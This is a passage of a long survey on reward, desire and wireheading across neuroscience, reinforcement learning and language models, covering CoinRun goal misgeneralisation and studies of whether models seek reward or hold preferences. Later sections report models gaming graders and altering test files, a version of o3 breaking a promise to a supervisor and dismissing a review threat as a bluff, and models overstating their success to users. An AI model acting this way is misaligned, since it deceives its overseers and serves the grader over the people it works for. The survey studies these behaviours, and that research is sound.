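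The timing argument is weaker than it looks. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that the monkey expects something good at the light because its brain treats juice as a reward, so its desire for juice explains the expectation that moves it. Pober's theory also has trouble with the rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it now refuses to eat. If pressing the lever still raises the rat's expected reward, the theory suggests that the rat wants the pellets. On the original theory, the rat doesn't want them, which is the more natural answer.

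The two theories also differ on how much blame addicts deserve. Drugs flood the reward system with dopamine, and on Pober's reading of the evidence, this keeps the system's expectation of reward from the drug higher than the reward the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that this strengthens the addict's urge to take the drug without strengthening the desire for it. They conclude that an addict deserves less blame than someone whose desire for the drug is as strong as the addict's total urge. Pober counts the extra expectation as desire, so on his view this excuse fails, though he allows that there may be others.

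### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting something from liking it. In 1991 he and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat by electrically stimulating part of the hypothalamus. Rats that enjoy a taste stick out their tongues in a steady rhythm and lick their paws, reactions that Berridge regards as related to the facial expressions of people and other primates. The stimulated rats ate without showing these signs. Berridge concluded that the stimulation had made the food attractive without making it pleasant. He calls this attraction incentive salience, or "wanting".

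Tan uses the result against the idea that rewards must give pleasure, but it may also be a problem for the reward theory. Schroeder identified the reward system with brain structures that he believed calculate reward. Berridge thinks that the same structures make things attractive, and Pober admits to translating Berridge's findings into terms that Berridge rejects. If Berridge is right, the system contributes to desire by drawing animals towards things, which is closer to the motivation theory.

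Pober replies that the reward theory needs only a system that does the right job, whichever parts of the brain do it. This saves the theory but leaves a problem for Schroeder's approach, which promised to settle what desire is by finding out what in the brain produces its effects. The approach can't do that while neuroscientists disagree about what the relevant part of the brain does.

### Ice cream and books

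People may have reward functions as well as desires, and the two need not match. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin defines a person's reward function as the innate disposition to treat certain things as valuable for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of company probably have positive values, and injury and illness have negative ones. Ice cream, books, sports and particular friends are not part of the reward function, because we have to learn to value them. A woman can therefore want to finish her novel for its own sake even though novels are not part of her reward function.

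This function describes the starting point from which the woman learned to want things, and with different experiences she might have wanted others. It is therefore not simply a record of what she wants. It also doesn't express a designer's preferences, because it was produced by natural selection, which has none.

Butlin also doubts whether people have a single reward function. The brain seems to learn values in several ways, and each might use its own reward function. If so, there may be no single answer to what a person finds rewarding, even though she can easily say what she wants.

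### Football and the button

In standard reinforcement learning, the reward both trains the agent and defines what it should achieve. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that this creates a puzzle about people and animals. Whatever plays the role of reward in us has to be simple enough for the brain to produce innately as a teaching signal, but it also has to be what we are ultimately trying to get, and few things seem to meet both requirements.

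Nativism identifies reward with the innate signals produced by things such as food, sex and injury. These make good teaching signals, but it is hard to believe that they are all we aim at. If they were, a mathematician would work on a proof only as an indirect way to get more of the signals that come from food or company, and a father would love his daughter for the same reason. De Font-Reaulx compares this objection to the familiar one against the view that people want only pleasure.

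Nativists can lengthen the list of innate rewards. Butlin mentions the proposal that progress in learning is itself rewarding, in which case the mathematician doesn't need a further reason. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, adds that innate rewards can attach to new objects. For example, a boy watches the Detroit Lions with his father and friends. He enjoys their company and the athletic play, and eventually he finds the team's success rewarding in itself. His love of the team grew out of innate rewards, but he doesn't support it in order to get them.

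This answers much of the first objection but less of the second, which concerns wireheading, the direct stimulation of one's own reward signal. Rats will press a bar to stimulate their dopamine pathways electrically, and Schultz and colleagues report that rats often prefer this to food and sex. If the signal is what we are trying to get, the best possible life would be spent pressing such a button. De Font-Reaulx points out that we regard similar behaviour in people, such as compulsive doomscrolling, as a problem, and that we can resist it when we think about it. Attachment doesn't answer this objection, because a football fan could get the signal from the button without any football.

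### Choosing one's own goals

In 2019, the neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield instead proposed a goal-based view, in which reward is the achievement of goals that a person has acquired, such as raising happy children or proving a theorem. On this view, reward expresses the agent's own preferences by definition, and wireheading is no longer attractive because stimulating the brain's reward system directly doesn't achieve those goals.

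But de Font-Reaulx asks where the goals come from. If we learn them, the learning needs some standard of success, which the goals were supposed to provide. He also doubts that a goal like proving a theorem can do the same job as the taste of sugar, because sugar gives a signal with every mouthful and a proof may come once in a lifetime or never.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a way for an agent to choose its own goals. Once it has chosen one, it gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. To choose between goals, it adds up the temporal-difference errors it expects on the way to each:

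U(s) = the expected value of δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

Each error contains the estimated value of the next state and subtracts that of the present one. If the estimates V̂ stay fixed while the agent adds up the errors, all but the first cancel, as the potentials did in reward shaping. This leaves

U(s) = V(s) − V̂(s)

where V(s) is the value the agent would really achieve and V̂(s) is what it expected. It is therefore drawn to goals that will go better than it expects.

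Suppose a girl can do an easy maze or a hard one. She knows the easy one perfectly, so its true and estimated values are both 0.9, and U, the difference between them, is 0. If the hard one has a true value of 0.6 and she expects only 0.2, then U = 0.4 and she chooses it. Once she has mastered it, her estimate matches the true value, U falls to 0, and she moves on. An agent that maximised value instead would keep solving the easy maze.

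The rule also discourages an agent that can choose its own rewards from declaring every state rewarding. The agent would soon expect those rewards, and its prediction errors would fall to 0. Gershman allows for agents that also care about value itself, by giving value some weight in the choice.

Gershman cites experiments in which four- and five-year-olds had to get a pencil from a wall. When an adult asked for a pencil, most of them took one within easy reach. When the adult suggested playing a game to get it, they tended to jump for a higher one. In another test, children who had to fetch stickers from a box walked straight to it, but most of those told to play followed a spiral on the floor. This is good evidence that children set themselves goals and pursue them sensibly. It is weaker evidence for Gershman's formula, since jumping may be fun for other reasons.

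Even if the formula is right, the agent hasn't chosen it. Sripada argues that an agent can learn its reward function only by using a higher-order reward function that it has from the start. Gershman's agent chooses its goals, but its preference for pleasant surprises is built in. So the proposal explains where goals come from by relying on a kind of nativism about how we choose them.

A second proposal derives both the agent's rewards and its way of describing the world from its goals. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. If you want to walk to the park and don't care how, every route that gets you there counts as the same. If you also want a coffee on the way, you need to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. Standard reinforcement learning starts with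 a list of states and attaches rewards to them, whereas here the goal determines both which differences matter and which outcomes are better.

Aronowitz similarly argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that we can't find all our values in the rewards and expected values that our brains represent. Both proposals make it less likely that a reward function alone could specify everything an agent cares about. But Amir and colleagues start from a goal the agent already has, so they don't explain where goals come from.

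### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own solution, evidentialism, assigns the two roles of reward to different things. Reward signals are evidence of how valuable something is, and the agent tries to get the value itself, which he calls basic value. He compares the signals to those from the retina, which we use to judge how far away a tree is, although our judgement is about the tree, not the retina.

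In the formal model, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to s′ by action a. The agent never observes θ. It receives signals whose probabilities depend on θ, and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief b(θ). Its estimate of a state's value is then an average over the possibilities:

V(s) = Σ b(θ) V_θ(s)

where V_θ(s) is the value the state would have if θ were correct. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal is always the same as the value.

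Suppose a woman doesn't know whether swimming in cold water has a basic value of 1 or 0, and thinks both equally likely. If it is 1, a swim feels good 80 per cent of the time, and if it is 0, only 30 per cent. After one swim that feels good, the probability that it is 1 rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 73 per cent. After a second, it is about 88 per cent. Now suppose she learns that her tea had contained a drug that makes everything feel good. The swims would then have felt good in either case, so they aren't evidence for either value, and she goes back to 50 per cent.

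Evidentialism deals with wireheading by holding that pressing the button would only produce false evidence, much like an optical illusion. The theory also explains how reflection can change what we want without a new reward signal, as when someone wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less.

An agent can learn without Bayes' rule by putting the signal in place of the reward in the usual temporal-difference update. In a world with a finite number of states, its estimates approach the correct values if the signal for each step is right on average, but not if the signal is systematically misleading. Suppose healthy food has basic value, but the signal responds to sugar. The agent then gives cake a high estimate and lentils a low one, and more meals only reinforce the mistake.

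The button is misleading in this way. An agent that uses the simple update can't tell where its signals come from, so it will learn to value the button highly, as the rats seem to. Evidentialism protects against wireheading only when the agent can recognise a false signal and discount it.

The agent also needs to know from the beginning what its signals are evidence of. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that if rewards depend on something the agent can't perceive, the agent can't in general learn to solve the problem. Some link between signal and value therefore has to be built in, and evidentialists will need something like nativism to account for it.

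The hardest question is what makes an estimate of basic value correct. De Font-Reaulx denies that his view requires values to exist in the world. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. Kurt's estimates of how holy things are can explain everything he does, even if nothing is holy. That seems right about Kurt's behaviour, but if nothing is holy, his signals can't mislead him about what is, and his estimates have no correct value to approach. The claim that the button gives false evidence needs some standard of truth. Evolution might supply one, since a taste for sugar presumably helped our ancestors find nourishing food, but it isn't clear why a person should care about that standard.

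### The agent and the demon

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, also separates the teaching signal from what the agent wants, but he doesn't use the concept of basic value. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes a learner that plans ahead as an agent with desires, together with a little demon that edits them. The demon sees the reward signal. If the agent's desire for something is 10 points and getting it brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses crude rules, such as adjusting the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about.

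On this account, reward can shape an agent's desires without being something the agent desires. The agent might still come to want reward. Byrnes calls this a weak wireheading drive if the agent also wants other things, and a strong one if it wants nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak kind, and blocking helps to explain why. Suppose a child learns that sweets taste good. When she later learns that a signal in her brain accompanies the taste, there is no prediction error left, so the learning process doesn't change her desires, and she keeps wanting sweets rather than the signal. The AI researcher Alex Turner makes a related argument about trained networks.

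Desires can override the reward that shaped them. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking the drug would produce innate reward, but they plan using their learned values, which make taking it undesirable. Some people who are already addicted take a medicine, such as naltrexone for opioids, that makes the drug less rewarding.

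Byrnes also makes nativism more plausible by allowing thoughts to trigger innate rewards. For example, someone may realise an hour after a conversation that a puzzling remark was a compliment, and feel the reward then. If a reward function responds to thoughts as well as to taste and touch, it could shape desires for things as abstract as fairness.

An evidentialist can also explain the refusal of the drug, by saying that its pleasures would be misleading evidence. The two accounts differ more over how we should feel about changes to our own desires. Byrnes prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if that changed one day. But he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. If he ultimately wanted an accurate estimate of value, he should be willing to accept either change, provided it came from good evidence. A parent usually objects to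 the second change without asking about the evidence, because she wants her children to be all right.

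## The CoinRun agent: does training by reward instil a desire for it?

The video game CoinRun gives a simple example of the gap Byrnes describes between the reward that trains an agent and what the agent wants. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle levels they haven't seen in training. The player's character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward comes from collecting the coin.

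### Past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on many of these levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The coin always lay next to the wall at the right end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places in new levels. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

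The reward of 10 expresses the preference of the people who set up the game, who wanted the character to collect coins. The agent behaved as if it had a different aim. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that fell into the first pit, by contrast, would have failed for lack of skill.

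When the researchers moved the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents later missed it much less often, and moving it more often helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which Shah co-wrote, found that even agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line. When the researchers gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape.

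In a third game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

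### Two goals with the same score

Let R be the reward for touching the coin, and let R′ be a hypothetical reward of 10 for reaching the end wall. In the training levels, an agent earns 10 under both if it reaches the end and 0 if it doesn't. Every policy therefore has the same return under R and R′, and a method that learns only from rewards would change the network in the same way under either. A perfect training score can't show whether the agent learned to pursue the coin or the wall.

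Something other than the reward must determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn whatever is simpler, or whatever gives more frequent feedback. "Go right" may be easier to learn than "find the coin", and the agent in the third game came across keys more often than it opened chests. The learning method matters too. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin by continuing to learn in levels with moved coins, even though it received no information about reward there.

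Including a few levels with a moved coin doesn't always solve the problem. If the coin is moved in 2 per cent of levels, an agent that always runs to the wall and misses every moved coin still averages 9.8 out of 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if such levels are rare enough, training that comes close to the highest average reward can still produce an agent with the wrong goal. The paper proposes training the agent to minimise its largest shortfall from the best possible reward in any level. An agent that runs past the coin falls short by 10 in a level with a moved coin and by 0 in an ordinary one, so this method emphasises the levels with a moved coin. In the original experiment, moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels was enough to make a large difference.

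### What one reward does to a network

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents do not, in general, try to maximise reward. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent with one of these methods.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between going right, which has a reward of 1, and going left, which has a reward of 0. Its whole policy depends on one adjustable number, θ:

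P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ)

At the start θ = 0, so the agent goes right half the time. After each choice, the simplest policy-gradient method makes this change:

θ ← θ + α × reward × g

Here α is the step size, and g is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with θ. If the agent goes right, g = 1 − P(right), and if it goes left, g = −P(right).

Let α = 1. If the agent goes left, the reward is 0 and θ stays the same. If it goes right, θ rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of going right rises to 0.62. The next time it goes right, θ rises to about 0.88 and the probability to 0.71. After enough repetitions it almost always goes right.

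The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. A reward of 2 with a step size of ½ would have produced the same agent, and nobody would say that the agent wants a larger step size. The trained agent is just θ, which makes it go right and contains no information about reward. If we stop training and move the reward to the left, the agent still goes right.

A large network could contain much more than θ, including a representation of reward. The example shows only that training by reward doesn't require such a representation. Turner also predicted that trained networks would not come to care mainly about reward. He imagined someone who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's computations are about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations. Suppose the robot later discovers what the button does. If it cares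 about clearing up, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

One objection is that training selects for whatever gets the most reward, so it should eventually produce agents that seek reward. Turner replied that training selects equally for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training levels, an agent that heads for red objects does just as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but most people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

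There are also theorems that certain learning methods will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner pointed out that these theorems assume the agent tries every action over and over in every situation, which would soon destroy a real robot.

De Font-Reaulx distinguishes reward as a brain's teaching signal from reward as its target, and the same distinction applies here. Turner argues convincingly against assuming that the signal must become the target. His prediction about what networks will care about is less certain, because it depends on what the networks have learned about reward.

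### Systems that can think about reward

Some programs do aim at reward, such as one that looks several moves ahead and picks the move with the highest predicted reward. Turner's critics add that a policy-gradient method might produce a network that has learned to plan like this internally, so the training method alone doesn't show whether an agent aims at reward. But such a planner aims at the reward it predicts, so if it learned to predict reward from the original CoinRun levels, it might predict 10 points at the wall and run past the coin too.

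A more serious reply concerns systems that know they are in training. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argue that training strengthens any motive that produces behaviour which gets the motive selected. Suppose ten tests determine the reward for a program, and one of them is wrong. A model that wants to write correct code passes nine, but a model that wants reward works out what output the faulty test accepts and passes all ten, so training favours the model that wants reward.

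Wanting reward is also useful in every task. A model that has learned separate habits for mazes and sonnets has no suitable habit for its first spreadsheet task, but a model that wants reward can start at once by working out what will earn it. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that a collection of narrower motives could do equally well if developers use only a few kinds of reward. A model with an unrelated long-term aim could also do well, by earning reward so that developers keep it and give it influence later. All three kinds of model might behave identically in training.

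Language models also weaken part of Turner's original case. He argued that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training, when an agent has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner accepts this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

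He still thinks people misread the evidence. A model that writes the expected answers to some tests straight into its program gets a high score in a way nobody intended, but it needn't care about the score itself. Changing the code that calculates its reward would be better evidence that it does. When the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude the chance to do this in about 33,000 trials, Claude almost never did.

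### Odd numbers and broken promises

Some models do reason explicitly about how they will be scored. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that this became more common as the company trained its model o3 to be more capable, before any safety training. But the model's written reasoning often didn't make clear why it acted as it did.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a more direct test. The researchers asked models for an even number but hinted that an odd number would earn the reward. A version of o3 from late in this training followed the hint more often than an early version or the released model. It sometimes did so even when the researchers told it that this would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning if it used the hint. In some cases it decided the threat of review was a bluff.

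A hint in the prompt is hard to interpret, since a model may take it for an instruction or a trap. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed before testing them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos. For one copy, the documents said that the automatic grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they said the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and the users liked, not how any model behaved. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated:

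gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them − rate when the users favour them

The gap is positive if a model's answers favour the grader's preferences, negative if they favour the users' preferences, and about zero if they favour neither. The documents had to describe both sets of preferences, because a model with information only about the grader's might answer as if users shared them.

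To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained each model to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which one every time. On three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think its training hadn't fully worked.

They then tested four versions of o3 from successive stages of its training, again before safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 kinds of programming task, grew during training. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

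In another test, the model could finish its task only with a certain editing tool, but to get access to the tool it had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
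|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the main effect of its belief about the grader was to make it honest when it thought honesty would score well.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by altering the test files when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on programming tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so the models seem to have learned something more general than one way to cheat.

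Evidence also comes from inside networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of the grader. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. So unlike the one-number agent, this model has a representation of the grader and uses it.

### Pleasing the grader

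Like the tests on rats, these experiments change what a model believes its actions will bring and then check whether its behaviour follows. A model that used comprehensions out of habit would use them in both conditions. The results are therefore good evidence that these models' beliefs about the grader guide some of their behaviour. However, the evidence comes mostly from short programming tasks, and only one training run shows the tendency growing. The researchers also had to refine the documents and the training at length before the method worked reliably, so a small difference between conditions in a new model might just mean that its beliefs hadn't changed properly.

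Turner has set a stricter standard for saying that a model seeks reward. If the model had to choose between getting reward and completing the task, it would have to choose reward more than 70 per cent of the time in varied situations. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 results don't meet this standard, because the model tried to satisfy the grader rather than tamper with it. But they count against his 2022 expectation that reward would be only a minor motive, at least for models at this stage of training.

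It is also unclear whether the late version of o3 wanted the grader's approval for its own sake. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest telling a model truthfully that it will get a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward would do it, while one that wants influence later might refuse, because complying would give developers a reason to retrain it. According to *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, this kind of test doesn't work on the late version of o3, because the model reasons at such length about what the testers want it to think, and its answer then fits almost any explanation.

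*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* accepts that models can adapt to what they think a grader wants, but argues that many of their faults in everyday use are reflexes left over from training. For example, a model may keep making its work look more successful than it is. If a user objects, the model readily agrees that the user dislikes this, then does it again, much like the rat that keeps pressing for pellets it won't eat. If the model were trying to please the user, or even to fool the user into being pleased, the objection should have changed its behaviour. The same model could act on reflex in one setting and pursue approval in another.

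The grader's rewards express what the developers want, but imperfectly, because the developers wanted working programs and the grader also rewarded altered test files. The rewards don't express the model's preferences, even if the model seeks reward. A model that switches from comprehensions to loops as soon as it believes that loops score better prefers whatever earns approval, so it would be wrong to infer a preference for comprehensions from the grader's rules. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accordingly treats tampering with the reward as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. An agent that cared only about its reward signal would have failed to learn the intended goal of CoinRun, just like one that runs past the coin.

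### The coin, the wall or the right

The CoinRun agent may not even have been pursuing the end of the level. Like the system that Kenton and colleagues analysed, it had an actor that chose moves and a critic that predicted reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and that having a coin in view made no discernible difference to them. They then changed the end wall so that the character could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but all 114 times the actor got there, it ran through the wall and kept going.

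The main theories of desire give different answers. On Schroeder's theory, the agent wanted the coin during training, if it represented the coin at all, because the coin triggered learning. On Pober's theory, it wanted the wall, where the expected reward was highest. On the motivational theory, it wanted to go right, because it was disposed to do so. The reward function refers only to the coin, which was the worst of these three predictors of what the agent did when the researchers moved things around.

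"The agent wants to go right" predicts better, but it may attribute too much to the agent. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation with the method that Orseau and colleagues developed for telling agents from devices. They tried it in a small grid where the computation was manageable. The method gave a path to the goal's old position a probability of more than 99.9 per cent of coming from an agent, and a path that got stuck about 7 per cent. They didn't do this calculation for CoinRun, where the mechanical rule "run right, and jump if something is in the way" is a serious alternative to the goal of getting as far right as possible. Running through the wall fits both. A level in which the only route to the right began with a long detour to the left would distinguish the two, because an agent with the goal would take the detour and one with the rule would run into the barrier.

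The mouse in the maze has already passed a test of this kind. Every maze had a different layout, and the mouse often had to move away from the top right corner before it could reach it, so no simple rule about which way to run would have got it there. This is good reason to say that the corner was the mouse's goal, even though it was only ever rewarded for getting the cheese.

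## Language models choosing tasks: do they have preferences?

CoinRun's developers could define its reward in one line, because a program can check whether the character has touched the coin. Nobody can write such a rule to check whether an answer is helpful or a letter is tactful, so developers of language models often build a reward function from people's preferences.

### A reward made from comparisons

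Developers show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that fits the raters' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(a rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The difference is 1, and e^−1 is about 0.37, so the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 1/1.37, or 73 per cent. A difference of 2 would give 88 per cent, and equal scores give 50 per cent. If the rater in fact chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

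Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 103 and 102 would fit the raters' choices as well as 3 and 2. The language model then learns, by reinforcement learning, to write answers with high scores. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change which answers are best when each answer gets a single score at the end, whereas adding a constant to the reward for every step in the maze made it best to stay inside.

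The reward reflects the raters' preferences to the extent that the developers' instructions allow, but it may not match any one rater's. Suppose that 73 raters out of 100 always prefer the shorter of two answers and 27 always prefer the longer one. The fitted difference in reward between the answers is about 1, the same as if each rater chose the shorter one 73% of the time. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Utility Engineering* against confusing a reward model with the values of the language model it helps to train. To find out what the language model prefers, if it prefers anything, we have to look at its own choices.

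### Twenty models pick their work

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered pairs of tasks to twenty language models from ten developers. Each model had to name its choice in the first line of its reply and then do that task. Butlin doubted whether language models trained only to predict text are agents, but developers usually train chat models like these further.

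In one experiment, models chose between doing a task and doing twice as much of it, such as converting 20 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius or converting 40. The tedious tasks included these conversions, sorting words and writing Roman numerals. The creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same length of output. A model that just tended to write less would have avoided the longer version equally often for both. The difference was larger in more capable models, most clearly among the nine that always reason before they answer.

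A second experiment used 200 questions in the style of Quora. Twenty were what Wang and colleagues call leisure questions. The researchers let models write essays about anything they liked, then had a language model invent a question that each essay might answer. An essay on mycology, for instance, became a question about what makes fungi so special. Nearly every model favoured the leisure questions, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgements came last.

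To measure these preferences, Wang and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry rule to the models' choices, with an extra term for any habit of picking the first option. They report the results in Elo points, the scale used in chess, where a difference of 1 in Bradley-Terry score is about 174 points. The best-liked and least-liked kinds of question were typically more than 600 points apart, so a model would choose the best-liked kind 97 per cent of the time. Models also avoided obscene questions and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

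The third experiment used office work from nine sectors of the economy. Professional, scientific and technical tasks ranked highest and real estate tasks lowest. The researchers cut off each reply after 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

The models ranked types of question more similarly than they ranked job sectors. Across pairs of models, the median correlation between rankings was 0.79 for question types and 0.53 for sectors, and some pairs' sector rankings were barely correlated.

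Wang and colleagues measured coherence by counting cycles like the lamp trader's, in which a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of options. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. But some of the weaker models' cycles came from a bias towards options in a particular position. Llama 3.3 70B chose the first of two office tasks over the second by 257 to 1. When models with a strong position bias were excluded, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for office work, which could easily be chance. So the evidence that more capable models are more coherent is fairly good for questions but weak for office work.

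Wang and colleagues compare their design to economics experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose honestly. This works with people because we already know that they want money, but whether a language model cares which task it does is the question under study. A model might choose leisure questions because it produces that kind of text most easily, or it might choose whatever it expects a grader to like, as late versions of o3 seemed to do.

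The results show that we can't predict a model's choices from the reward used to train it. As Wang and colleagues point out, developers often reward models for tedious work, and their customers want it done, yet many models choose less of it when they can. The researchers call such preferences emergent, but they couldn't test where the preferences came from because they had no access to the models from before this later training.

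### Asking models what they want

Mazeika and colleagues had earlier studied stated preferences by describing 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asking 23 models which of two they would prefer. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The larger the model, the closer the utility it assigned to a gamble came to the average utility of the gamble's outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

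Some of the rankings were unexpected and disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference if asked directly.

A model can show few cycles among choices made on the same day and still be incoherent over time. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. Suppose, for illustration, that a sum due in n months is worth the sum divided by 1 + 0.1n. Then $1,000 in twelve months is worth $455 today and $1,050 in thirteen months is worth $457, so an agent with this curve would choose to wait for the larger sum. Twelve months later, the $1,000 is available at once and the $1,050, still a month away, is worth only $955. The agent would now switch to the $1,000, and a dealer could charge it a fee for switching.

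Mazeika and colleagues also made the models answer "A" or "B". Under that rule, the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would have had to name one, and nobody could have told from her answer that she had no preference.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much this matters. They had 24 models compare sixteen values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract, then ranked the same values by each model's choices in 3,000 invented dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both tests, the match between the two rankings varied widely. It usually improved when they could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, presumably because only its firmer opinions counted.

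When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. This happened because Mahajan and colleagues left the neutral answers out of the rankings and some models gave almost no other answers, not because their choices contradicted their stated values. If a model answers "depends" to 2,900 of 3,000 dilemmas, its ranking rests on the other 100. "Depends" is often the right answer, since whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on who is asking and why.

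A model that answers "equal" may be indifferent between the options or have a gap in its preferences, and Thornley's test of adding a dollar to one option could distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues object to an earlier study with a similar design on the grounds that choices in invented dilemmas are hardly revealed preferences, because the model never has to carry them out. The same objection would apply here.

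### Paris, Lyon and a third portfolio

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, take their measurements from the scores a model computes before it writes. For every token that could come next, the model has a score, and the chance of each token is

P(i) = e^(u_i/τ) / Σ e^(u_j/τ)

where u_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and τ, the temperature, sets how random the output is. If only "A" and "B" are possible and τ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry rule again, and a score gap of 1 means that the model writes "A" 73 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 2 it would do so 62 per cent of the time. Buchanan and Foster treat the scores as utilities.

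The formula by itself is no evidence of preference, because it holds for every word a language model writes. After "the capital of France is", the model gives "Paris" a higher score than "Lyon", but this doesn't show that it prefers Paris. We can call these scores utilities as easily as we can the twitching robot's points. The scores bear on whether the model has preferences only if they still work as evaluations of the options when other things change.

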